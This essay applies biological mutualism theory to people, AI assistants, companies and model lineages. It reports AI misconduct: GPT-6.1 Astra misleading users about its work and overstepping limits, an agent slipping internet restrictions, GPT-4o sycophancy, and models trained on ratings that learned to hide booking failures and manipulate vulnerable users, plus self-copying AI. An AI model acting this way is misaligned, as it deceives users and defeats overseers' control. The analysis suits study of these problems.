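Partner choice and sanctions can be merged when the question is only whether poor partners will spread. A strain's total number of living cells across all of a plant's nodules reflects both its success in entering nodules and its success once inside. A researcher who measured that total for good and bad strains could call the whole difference partner choice, as Sachs and colleagues would, and still make the same prediction.

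The combined effect of the two mechanisms is not enough to predict what happens when something changes. A mutant with the right signals gets past the root, whereas the plant's response inside a nodule weakens when strains share it. Knowing only that the plant "uses partner choice" would not show which change is dangerous. For most practical purposes it is therefore better to keep "sanction" and "partner choice" in their narrow senses and treat the 2004 usage as a heading that covers both.

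Costly punishment should not be classed as partner choice, because it benefits the punisher only if the partner later behaves differently, whereas choice and sanctions can benefit the actor even if the partner's behaviour doesn't change.

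## Identifying the partners and the losses in repeated human-AI interaction

In a soybean, it is clear who the partners are and what the bacteria in a starved nodule lose, but neither is obvious when one side is an AI system. A person who gives up after a bad answer might be refusing one conversation, an assistant that has stored facts about them, the model that produced the answer, or the company that runs the model. The AI side's loss differs in each case, and sometimes it loses nothing.

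A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, which developers set through training. A company can run many identical copies of a model at once. An assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT consists of a model and the software and stored information around it. OpenAI can replace the model without renaming the assistant.

### Three relationships

The table separates three relationships: between a person and an assistant, between that person and the company behind the assistant, and between a developer and a model lineage, which is a series of models that the developer builds or trains from earlier ones.

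| Relationship | What passes to the AI side | What passes back | How long the tie lasts | What counts as cheating | What the AI side loses when refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and assistant | Requests, corrections, personal details | Answers and finished work | Until the person stops, though the model may change in the meantime | The assistant misreports what it did, or goes beyond what the person allowed | One person's use; the model keeps running for everyone else |
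| Person and company | Fees, and conversations that can serve as training data | Access, storage and updates | While the account stays open | The company gives worse service than it sold, or the person takes the service and breaks its terms | Income and training data |
| Developer and model lineage | Computing power, training, copies, release | A model that the developer can sell and build on | From one version to the next | A version does well in tests and badly in use | Release, and with it use and copying; sometimes continued operation or a place in later training |

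Only the company easily fits the definition of a cheater, because it can clearly gain by giving less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays 20 a month, good service costs the company 12 and poor service 5, and a satisfied subscriber stays for ten months. Good service earns the company 8 a month, or 80 in total. Poor service earns 15 a month, so cheating earns less than good service if the subscriber notices and leaves within five months (at most 75), and more if the subscriber takes six months to leave (90). If a new subscriber is ready to replace the one who left, the company loses less, as a cleaner fish does when another client is waiting.

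When an assistant skimps on an answer, the company may save some computing, but the model, unlike a cheating rhizobium, gets no extra copies. In the conditions given earlier for choice and sanctions, the cost of serving, *c*, is therefore roughly zero for the assistant, and withholding can't spread by saving that cost. Assistants do sometimes serve people badly, but the explanation has to come from how the company trained and deployed the model.

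One act can also appear in all three rows. Cancelling a subscription ends one person's use of the assistant, costs the company its fee and removes conversations that might have helped train a later model. Anyone adding up the losses should count the cancellation only once, as with the flowers a yucca drops.

### What persists between conversations

The person remembers earlier conversations whatever the settings, but what the assistant retains depends largely on the person's choices. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two kinds of memory in ChatGPT. Saved memories are details someone explicitly asked it to remember, such as a dietary preference. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, though it doesn't retain every detail of them. A person can turn on saved memories alone, both kinds, or neither.

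Unlike a client fish with a cleaner, the person can also erase what the assistant has stored. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove the information, the person has to delete both, and also remove it from any files or connected apps that contain it. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In a temporary chat, OpenAI does not create or update memories, and it does not use the chat to improve its models while it remains temporary. A temporary chat is the closest thing here to a single encounter, although the person still remembers it.

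Stored memory changes the information a model receives when it answers a particular person, but not the model's parameters, so the same model still answers each person. A person who treats an assistant harshly or kindly may change how it responds to them in later chats without changing the model.

Conversations can affect the model itself only through training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Sharing is on by default for personal accounts, but people can turn it off and still keep their chat history, according to OpenAI's *Data controls FAQ*. If the setting is on, the training material may include saved memories as well as chats, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, but by default the company doesn't train on content from its Team,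 Enterprise or Education customers. Other companies set their own rules, so these points need checking for each assistant.

Personal memory and training are separate, so an assistant can remember someone whose conversations contribute nothing to later models. Even someone who does contribute supplies only a small share of the data. In a hypothetical pool of a billion conversations, 1,000 would be a millionth of the total. That share is only a rough guide to the person's influence, because developers select and weight their training data, but a single conversation would have to be unusual to matter much.

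Any change a conversation makes to a later model affects everyone who uses that model. A person who spends ten minutes correcting an assistant benefits from a stored memory of the correction, but any improvement to the next model goes mostly to strangers, including those who opted out of having their own conversations used for training. Similarly, the yucca that gave up a unit to kill a cheating moth's larvae shared the benefit with its 19 neighbours.

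### Why training is the hard case

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes preparing the training data, pre-training, post-training, and then evaluation and improvement after release. Pre-training produces a base model by adjusting the parameters until the model is good at continuing text. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves as an assistant, often by scoring its answers and adjusting the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

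The score, which engineers call a reward, is only a number in the calculation that changes the model's parameters. Unlike the bacteria that a plant feeds in its best nodules, the model doesn't receive anything it could use to make more copies of itself.

A sanction can make cheaters rarer without changing how any individual behaves. Suppose a host has 80 cooperative bacteria and 20 cheaters, each of which would normally leave one descendant, and it halves the cheaters' reproduction. The next generation has 80 cooperators and 10 cheaters, so the cooperators' share rises from 80% to 89%, and the cheaters have lost ten descendants. Now suppose that further training raises the share of tasks on which a model reports its work accurately from 80% to 89%. The user sees the same improvement, but training has altered one model, and the developer can still run as many copies of it as before, so if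 anything has lost out, it is the tendency to misreport.

Training also differs from a client fish chasing a cleaner, because a developer changes the model directly, according to the developer's criterion. The cleaner changes its own behaviour because biting now loses it food, and it could go back to biting if the client stopped chasing.

Breeding is a closer analogy for how developers select AI models. In an essay published by Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry defines domestication by control over reproduction: an animal is domesticated if people choose its mates, and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy. A developer that trains several candidate versions and builds on the best one is doing much the same as a dog breeder, since both select for what they want.

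The comparison with breeding fits the choice between versions better than the training of any one version. Breeders have to wait for useful variants to appear, whereas developers compute changes to a model's parameters and apply them. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey likens this process to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit improvements their parents acquired during life. So the developer both alters the partner and selects among altered partners, while a sanction resembles only the selection.

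Training can still favour something that looks much like cheating. Suppose a grader gives 1 to a task that looks finished, 0.4 to an accurate report of a half-finished one, and 0 to a false claim of completion that it catches. If it catches a fraction *q* of false claims, they score 1 − *q* on average, and training makes them more common when *q* is below 0.6. Poor service spreads here because the grader judges by appearances, as a legume does when it admits a strain with the right signals. The habit spreads within one model, and the model doesn't need to gain anything from it.

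### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and left work undone less often. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued tasks without checking with them, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky.

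In the table's terms, this version gave more in some respects and less in others. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reported that the model had also behaved more deceptively in tests than the previous version, and that OpenAI gave no new date when it confirmed the decision.

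The cancellation is clearly a refusal, but it does not clearly cause all four possible losses. The public will not use GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI will not run the copies that would have served them. It is less clear whether the model will keep operating, because cancelling a public release doesn't by itself end a company's internal use of a model. The lineage keeps its place in later training, since Digital Trends reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models.

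The rejected version may have no successors, but OpenAI may make several more versions from the same base model, much as a breeder may reject a puppy and keep its mother for another litter. If post-training introduced the faults, a new version from the same base might avoid them, but if they came from the base, later versions could inherit them. At the end of September OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

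The cancellation would count as a sanction only if it left the base model with fewer descendants, and nothing reported so far shows that it will. Similarly, beetle larvae can survive in the fruit that the Japanese red elder drops. If OpenAI drops the base model or makes fewer versions from it than planned, the lineage will have suffered a countable loss.

In the same month, OpenAI took another kind of measure and halted training on its most powerful models after an agent (a model working through a task by itself) found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company described GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case. Such a halt affects every model in training, including any that kept to their limits, and it delays the lineage without removing any version from it.

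### Could people and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Rainey and another biologist, Michael Hochberg, have argued that the relationship between people and AI could go well beyond mutualism. Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints the opening of their 2025 article. The article starts from the theory of major evolutionary transitions, in which units that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger individual, and natural selection then acts on the whole. Their main example is the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cell and its mitochondria.

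The argument for a similar change rests on dependence. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where Rainey works, lists the early signs that the two biologists see. People train AI systems, which then shape people's behaviour. AI systems already influence whom people choose as partners, what careers are open to them and their access to education. As people rely on AI for memory and decisions, managing without it may become harder. If groups of people with well-integrated AI systems did better than other groups, selection could begin to act on the combination of people and AI. People would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the hub for information.

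Rainey and Hochberg present this as speculation. Even in their scenario, the AI does not replicate, so only the people and the groups they form have descendants to lose.

Rainey (2023), *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a scenario in which a child's AI device receives its algorithms from the parents' devices. This is vertical transmission, as with mitochondria. A family with three children would pass on three copies and a childless family would pass on none, so an AI that harmed its user's chances of raising children would leave fewer copies of itself. This would be partner fidelity feedback. Today's assistants have no such feedback, because a company can give the same model to any number of people whether or not its earlier users did well.

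*Autogenic transitions in individuality* places both ideas in a larger scheme with three routes. In one, AI persists and changes the conditions of human evolution without reproducing. Rainey puts current language models here, describing them as "persistence without descent", and concludes that they remain largely outside full Darwinian individuality. In another, AI lineages reproduce and evolve independently, then enter partnerships with people. Their interests could diverge from people's, and Rainey expects such partnerships to need policing, sanctions or partner choice. The remaining route is the inherited device.

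The biological labels therefore matter most on the route Rainey thinks has not yet been taken, though he suggests one way companies could move towards it. Businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines and accumulated knowledge were held in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit new people around it, producing a descendant organisation that resembles its parent.

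How much someone depends on an assistant is poor evidence of who the partners are or what they could lose. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) grades human-AI relationships in five levels, from a tool that a person could drop without reorganising their thinking to a shared system in which person and AI jointly maintain and revise representations. He regards support for people's thinking as common today, stable two-way routines as emerging, and the top level as not established. He also notes that evolutionary and cognitive individuality can occur separately, so a person could think with an assistant every day while the assistant's copies fared no better or worse for it.

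### Whether a model has anything to lose

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that current AI systems don't have interests, using deception as the test case. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no intentions, but its genes become more or less common depending on whether the deception works, so something is at stake for the genes. He argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. On his view, its apparent deception is only imitated from training data. He also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

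Boudry was arguing against the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who had warned in April 2026 about "evolvable AI", systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, one of their concerns is that people will probably select such systems for capability, which may erode control over them. Their *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues in part that the origin of deception doesn't matter much, because deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training.

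They also argue that breeding can go wrong because developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare but catastrophic failures. In a hypothetical case where a fault appears in one task in 10,000, a test of 3,000 tasks will miss it about three times in four, and a million tasks in use will produce about 100 failures. Boudry rightly replies that breeders judged dogs by their outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. This shows that people can domesticate what they don't understand, but not that they can do it without accidents, and he grants that the opacity carries some risk.

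GPT-6.1 Astra bears on the central claim. OpenAI found the misreporting and cancelled the release, so the number of copies did depend on how the model behaved. If the tests had missed it, OpenAI would presumably have released the model and run many copies. Boudry could fairly answer that he was writing about deployed models, and that OpenAI was acting as a breeder. But domesticated plants and animals also have fitness, which doesn't require them to want descendants. For example, a strain of wheat that a breeder discards leaves no descendants.

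"No fitness to lose" is therefore too strong if fitness means only the number of copies or successors. In a joint paper, Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that the evolution of AI meets a minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that it becomes less Darwinian the more that people with foresight direct it. Current models probably lack interests in the biological sense, meaning traits that many generations of selection have shaped because they produced more copies. The labels for mutualism can apply to a partner without wants, such as a rhizobium, but only if poor service would leave it with more descendants if nothing stopped it. A model lineage seems to meet this condition mainly where poor work is mistaken for good work, because users and developers usually abandon a version that is visibly bad.

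The objection would be much weaker if models could reproduce without a developer's consent. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he and Friederich concede in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AIs "going feral" could gravely endanger human societies. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a deployed system, including the software around the model, has become evolvable enough to need controls.

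Self-copying would raise *u*, the value of a refused partner's outside option in the conditions given earlier. A model that can run only where its developer puts it gets nothing if the developer refuses it. A model that could keep copies running elsewhere would lose less from a cancelled release, and its lineage would lose nothing if those copies did as well as released ones.

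## Which distinctions survive in repeated human-AI interaction

A person, a company and a model lineage can lose different things when an exchange goes badly, so the four questions for assigning a case can have different answers in each relationship. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists and machine learning researchers, who study flattery, trust and partner selection but seldom use the biologists' labels.

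### Approval instead of benefit

Under partner fidelity feedback, a company would lose by serving people badly even if none of them complained or left, because they would be worse off and have less to give back. For example, if an assistant's accounting mistakes bankrupt a small firm, the company behind the assistant loses a subscriber even though nobody has discriminated against it. But a flat fee brings in the same amount whether the firm's profits double or halve, so the company loses nothing until the firm closes. The share of the extra output that returns to the helper (*s* in the earlier inequality for feedback) is therefore close to zero under a flat fee.

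Customers who cancel because the service is bad are discriminating, so their departure counts as choice or sanctions. Developers mostly get back approval, in the form of good ratings, continued use and revenue. A plant starved of phosphorus by its fungus grows less and has less carbon to trade, but a person flattered into a bad decision by an assistant can still give it a good rating, perhaps a better one than before.

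In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those it uses to score answers in training. It believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

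An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up to this result. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 for quality and 0.5 for approval, a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8, and training rewards a weighted average of the two scores. The candid answer earns the higher reward as long as approval has less than half of the weight. If approval starts with no weight and three changes each add 0.2, the candid answer still leads after two changes, but after the third the flattering answer leads by 0.64 to 0.58. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have made the model flattering.

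OpenAI admitted in its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help if people come to regret being flattered, but there is some reason to doubt that they do, or that they do so quickly.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people, in one of which 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more candid model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet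 they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 preprint, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality.

This is good evidence that approval can rise while the advice gets worse, but weaker evidence that users end up worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do just after one conversation, not whether friendships suffered or whether anyone came back to the model.

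Training on ratings can also reward cheating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed out of the users' sight, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about an error tended to rate it badly. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful habits only in the users who would reward it for doing so, even when they made up just 2% of the total. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training. Because the simulated users were language models, the experiment doesn't show how often real users' ratings produce this behavior.

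Two papers from 2026 offer some support for treating approval as a reasonable stand-in for benefit. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements that developers can use for training. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28% of cases, less agreeable in 20%, and no different in 52%. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where agreeing was right. In another collection, which sampled people from five countries, the preferred answers were slightly less agreeable when users made invalid moral claims.

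Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before training on people's preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often increases at this stage, and that a bias in the reward predicts the direction in which a model's behaviour will change. The two findings are compatible if preference training can increase sycophancy but usually starts from a model that is already sycophantic.

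These results weaken the case that approval causes most flattery. But partner fidelity feedback would have to make flattery unprofitable, and nobody has shown that approval reliably does this. In Chatbot Arena, people's preference for the more agreeable answer was strongest, at 23 points, where users made invalid moral claims. Yang and colleagues tested small models with published training recipes, so their tests can't show what thumbs-up ratings did to GPT-4o. Partner fidelity feedback therefore applies only weakly, in the rare cases where a user's ruin costs the company money.

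### Choosing between people and bots

Partner choice carries over better, and there is direct experimental evidence for it. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 975 people in groups of 15. Each group had five selectors and ten candidates, and in the mixed groups five of the candidates were GPT-4o bots. In every round a selector received 10 points and met two randomly chosen candidates. The selector could ask both one question, read their replies, and then keep the points or give them to one candidate. The gift tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return.

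In the mixed groups of the first study, bots returned 19.1 points on average and people 11.4. Selectors therefore gained about 9 points by choosing a bot instead of keeping their 10, and just over 1 by choosing a person. The table shows how often selectors chose each. In the remaining rounds they kept their points.

| Study and stage | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1: identity hidden, all rounds | 41% | 45% |
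| 2: identity shown, first two of 10 rounds | 36% | 53% |
| 2: identity shown, second half | 54% | 39% |
| 3: identity hidden, second half of 18 rounds | 50% | 41% |

When the researchers hid who was a bot, selectors tended to confuse bots with people, underestimating what bots would return by 5.4 points and overestimating people by 1.4. Bots wrote much longer messages, so a selector who always picked the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. When icons marked the bots, selectors avoided them at first, although they didn't expect bots to return less, and later preferred them. The same reversal occurred in the 18-round study.

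This comes close to an equal-terms test for choice in the narrow sense. Both candidates were available at the same time, answered the same question and competed for the same 10 points, and the selector decided before giving anything. But selectors learned only about bots and people in general, because the pairings changed every round and the players were unnamed. If one bot with the same icon as the others had returned nothing, selectors would have kept trusting it about as much as the rest, just as a legume admits a useless mutant that carries a good strain's signals.

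The experiment also couldn't show whether choosy people make an AI serve them better, because the researchers prevented the bots from learning. The human candidates could learn. Biological market theory predicts that candidates who lose business will offer more, but in the 10-round study the human candidates offered less. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a person who returned more would have improved only the reputation of people in general, so the other human candidates would have shared the gain.

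Other experiments suggest that the preference for bots depends on the setting. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants trusted an AI 62% of the time and a person 73%. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that trust and cooperation fell when ChatGPT took over the other player's decision, although participants often delegated their own decisions to it. Scientific American describes an earlier study in which an algorithm posing as a person was better than people at getting others to cooperate, but could not overcome their distrust once they knew it was an algorithm. Jiang and colleagues' selectors saw after each round what both candidates would have returned, whereas someone who picks one assistant over another rarely finds out how the other would have done.

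People may also be slow to react when an AI lets them down. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) had adults play repeated trust games with AI and human partners. Participants trusted both about equally at first, but over the rounds they invested more in the AI, were more willing to invest again after a loss, and adjusted less to its bad behaviour. Suppose someone's trust starts at 0.6 and they quit when it drops below 0.4. They quit after two bad rounds if each cuts their trust by 30%, but after four if each cuts it by 10%, so the slower reaction gives a cheater two more rounds. The subscriber in the earlier example also made poor service profitable by taking six months to leave.

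*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) points out that people can strongly prefer one of two agents that perform about equally well. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the model that gave them worse advice. If people turn down candid assistants more often than flattering ones, then *d* is smaller than *e* in the condition for choice, and no benefit from being chosen is large enough to favour candour. So people do choose between AI partners, but their choices don't necessarily keep the AI honest.

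### What it costs to leave

Partner choice also requires alternatives worth switching to. An assistant that has stored months of details about someone is more useful to them than an equally capable one that knows nothing about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person would lose 6 units of value by switching, in time spent explaining everything again, and that they expect to use an assistant for another 12 months. Their current assistant can then be worse than a rival by up to half a unit a month without losing them. This person is like a resident client fish with access to only one cleaning station.

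In a mutualism, a longer association strengthens feedback. Switching costs lengthen the association without strengthening feedback, because the person stays even if the service is somewhat poor, so the company gains less by making it good.

Researchers seem to have measured these harms only indirectly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before a question and found that the rate at which they agreed when the user needed correcting rose by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised this rate, even if it came from a different person, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. The users were synthetic and each model gave a single reply, so the result may not carry over to months of real use. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it does so broadly. If the effect is real,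 the memory that makes an assistant hard to leave can also make it worse by making it more sycophantic, which people may enjoy.

Attachment works in the same direction. Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more eager to return after one flattering conversation. Neither finding shows how much worse an assistant can get before an attached user leaves. An experimenter could test this by erasing the memory of a randomly chosen half of a group's assistants, then offering every user a slightly better rival.

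### Refusing a model and withdrawing one

OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 and withdrew the GPT-4o update after releasing it. These decisions differ in timing, as partner choice and sanctions do. In a mutualism, a cooperator loses slightly more if its host rejects it after it has used resources to provide its service. A model gives up nothing by serving people, so the timing makes no such difference to it. The developer does have sunk costs, but it has already paid for the training by the time it makes either decision.

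Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't undo the newer version's effects on the people who used it. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and watched how people responded over the weekend. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and stopped the bad advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

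The possibility of withdrawal can make a developer more willing to release an update. Suppose that testers' doubts leave a 40% chance that an update is bad, that the developer gains 10 from a good update, and that it loses 10 if it releases a bad one and then withdraws it. Releasing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, to the developer, so it releases the update. If a bad update also causes users a loss of 10, releasing is worth −2 to the developer and users combined. The developer has too little reason to refuse early because the users bear half of the loss from a late decision.

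The April decision was similar, though OpenAI has not described any such calculation. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests checked for it. OpenAI released the update and later called this "the wrong call". It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and personality, even when users' ratings look good. The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later fits that commitment, though other reasons could explain it.

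So early and late responses still differ in what the responder knows, which is one of the two reasons for separating them. Unlike a legume at the root, a developer can test performance before a release, but only the kinds of performance it thinks to measure. Widespread use exposed the flaw in GPT-4o within two days, so the flaw was not so rare that the tests missed it by bad luck.

Releases come in degrees, so one could object that no line separates early from late. OpenAI's small-scale test already put the update in front of real users, and the company plans a phase in which volunteers try models before launch. This gradual release resembles the fish that offer their eggs in small parcels. As with yuccas and their moths, the solution is to state openly when the exchange begins. A reasonable marker is the moment when people outside the company start to rely on the model's answers, which would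 make the small-scale test part of the exchange.

The effect of rejecting a model also depends on how long people have used it. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and people got back the version they were used to. If a company withdraws a model after a year, its users lose something familiar and perhaps much accumulated understanding. A later rejection therefore harms the users more, but not the rejected partner.

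### When leaving is the only penalty

Researchers can label a client fish's departure from a cleaning station as a sanction and its next visit to another station as a choice. A person who cancels one AI subscription and starts another does both at once. If leaving is all that a person can do, the two labels describe the same act.

Partner choice and sanctions can be distinguished when the relationship continues under a penalty. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who felt that ChatGPT was manipulating them stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. These people benefit immediately from avoiding the flattery, as a plant does from cutting supplies to a poor nodule, so their response looks like a sanction.

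But a sanction has to hurt the partner. In the earlier example, a subscriber paid 20 a month and good service cost the company 12. If the subscriber uses the assistant half as much and pays the same fee, the company's costs fall to about 6 and its profit rises from 8 to 14. The company may lose some training data, but otherwise it gains from the intended penalty. Cutting back costs the company money only where people pay by use. For ordinary subscribers, leaving is often the only response that does, so the existence of milder responses gives little reason to separate sanctions from partner choice in their case.

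The distinction between partner choice and sanctions is clearer when an AI company responds to its users. The company can turn a person away at sign-up, restrict an existing account or close it, and each has a different effect. It may need these options, since people also cheat. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) notes that people are often less willing to cooperate with an AI than with a person and more likely to exploit one.

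### Whether models respond to a penalty

Giving an answer a thumbs-down or rebuking an assistant in conversation takes a moment and helps only if the assistant does better later, so both have the form of costly punishment. Ratings can improve later answers through training, which changes the model instead of penalising it. A rebuke can improve later answers within the same conversation if the model responds to it.

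Researchers can look for such a response in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three OpenAI models play ten-round games, giving them a written record of the earlier rounds in each new one. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. It still defected throughout when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect just once. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3.

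With the usual payoffs, if GPT-4 cooperates in round 1 and defects from then on, it gets 45 points over the ten rounds and its partner gets 5. If it forgives from round 3 onwards, each gets 29. Not forgiving therefore raises GPT-4's score by 16 points but lowers the pair's total from 58 to 50.

GPT-4 responded to what its partner did, but the partner's defection was unprovoked, so the experiment shows how GPT-4 treated a cheater, not how it responded to punishment. Testing that would require the model to defect first and the partner to withhold cooperation until the model cooperated again. On this evidence, a person who responds to bad service by refusing to cooperate might make the model less cooperative.

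Other models behave differently. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the same game. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points in a repeated trust game than in a single round, as theory predicts if players care about the future, but Google's Bard did not. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that the wording of the instructions strongly affects how a model plays, so a single game is weak evidence of a fixed character.

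*Social Priors* (2026) compares models whose training made them more prosocial or more antisocial towards users of AI assistants. In a trust game, each model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. After ten rounds in which the other player repaid its trust, the antisocial models sent $7.3 to an ordinary person but only $3.7 to someone described as an AI assistant's user. The prosocial models sent about $8.6 to both. The models took their partner's record into account, but ten rounds of good treatment did not remove the antisocial models' bias from training.

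*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) had people describe abstract figures to a partner for 50 rounds. The partner was either another person or GPT-5, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. Pairs of people normally develop shared shorthand in such tasks. According to the full title, people and models both learn to form conventions, "just not with each other". If so, an assistant can adapt to its partner without adapting in the way a person needs.

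Even a model that responds well to a rebuke may not retain it. A person returns to the same assistant almost by default, but the rebuke helps later only if the assistant still has a record of it. With the numbers used earlier for a client fish that chases its cleaner, correcting an assistant for the sake of later conversations is worthwhile only if the correction has more than a one-half chance of persisting. Costly punishment of an AI therefore remains possible but unproven. The games are weak evidence for it, since most used models that developers have since replaced, and none tested whether a penalty makes an assistant more honest.

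### One withdrawal at two levels

When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it withdrew several changes at once, including new ways of using ratings and memory, and fresher data. If we count versions as the partners, the developer discriminated between them by moving all use from a poor version to a better one. This is partner choice in the 2004 sense and a sanction in the narrow sense.

The same withdrawal looks more like partner fidelity feedback if we count each change in the update separately. OpenAI couldn't keep or remove each change on its merits while they were all part of one model, so it withdrew the harmless ones with the rest. In the same way, a cooperative moth's larvae are lost when the plant drops a flower that a cheater has overloaded with eggs.

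To protect users, a developer only needs to know which version of the model is bad, but deciding which change to drop requires separating the effects of the changes. Withdrawing the whole update doesn't show which change caused the problem. If the update contains three changes, there are eight versions to compare, from the unchanged model to the one with all three. Testing each change alone would miss a fault that arises only when changes are combined.

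In the conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated, a model could harm 2% of users while treating the rest well. If approval rose from 50% to 90% among those 2% and stayed the same among everyone else, average approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points. A developer that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement.

A biologist who follows Shou closely might not call any of this feedback, because Shou's definition requires groups that differ by chance, and a developer decides what goes into an update. There are also few groups to select among, since OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year or so in ChatGPT. The objection is fair. "Feedback" here means only that the changes in one update are kept or withdrawn together, without the chance differences that natural selection would need to sort them. Only part of Shou's mechanism applies here,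 though the instruction to name the level still does.

### The verdicts

| Distinction | Does it carry over? | For which relationship | Evidence | Main objection to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback or discrimination | Weakly, because approval returns in place of benefit | Person and company | The GPT-4o update; Cheng and colleagues; simulations by Williams and colleagues | People's ratings favour flattery only slightly, and much of it is there before preference training |
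| Choice before the exchange | Yes, though people may choose for the wrong trait | Person and assistant; person and company | 975 people in Jiang and colleagues | Selectors judged bots as a group, and the bots could not learn |
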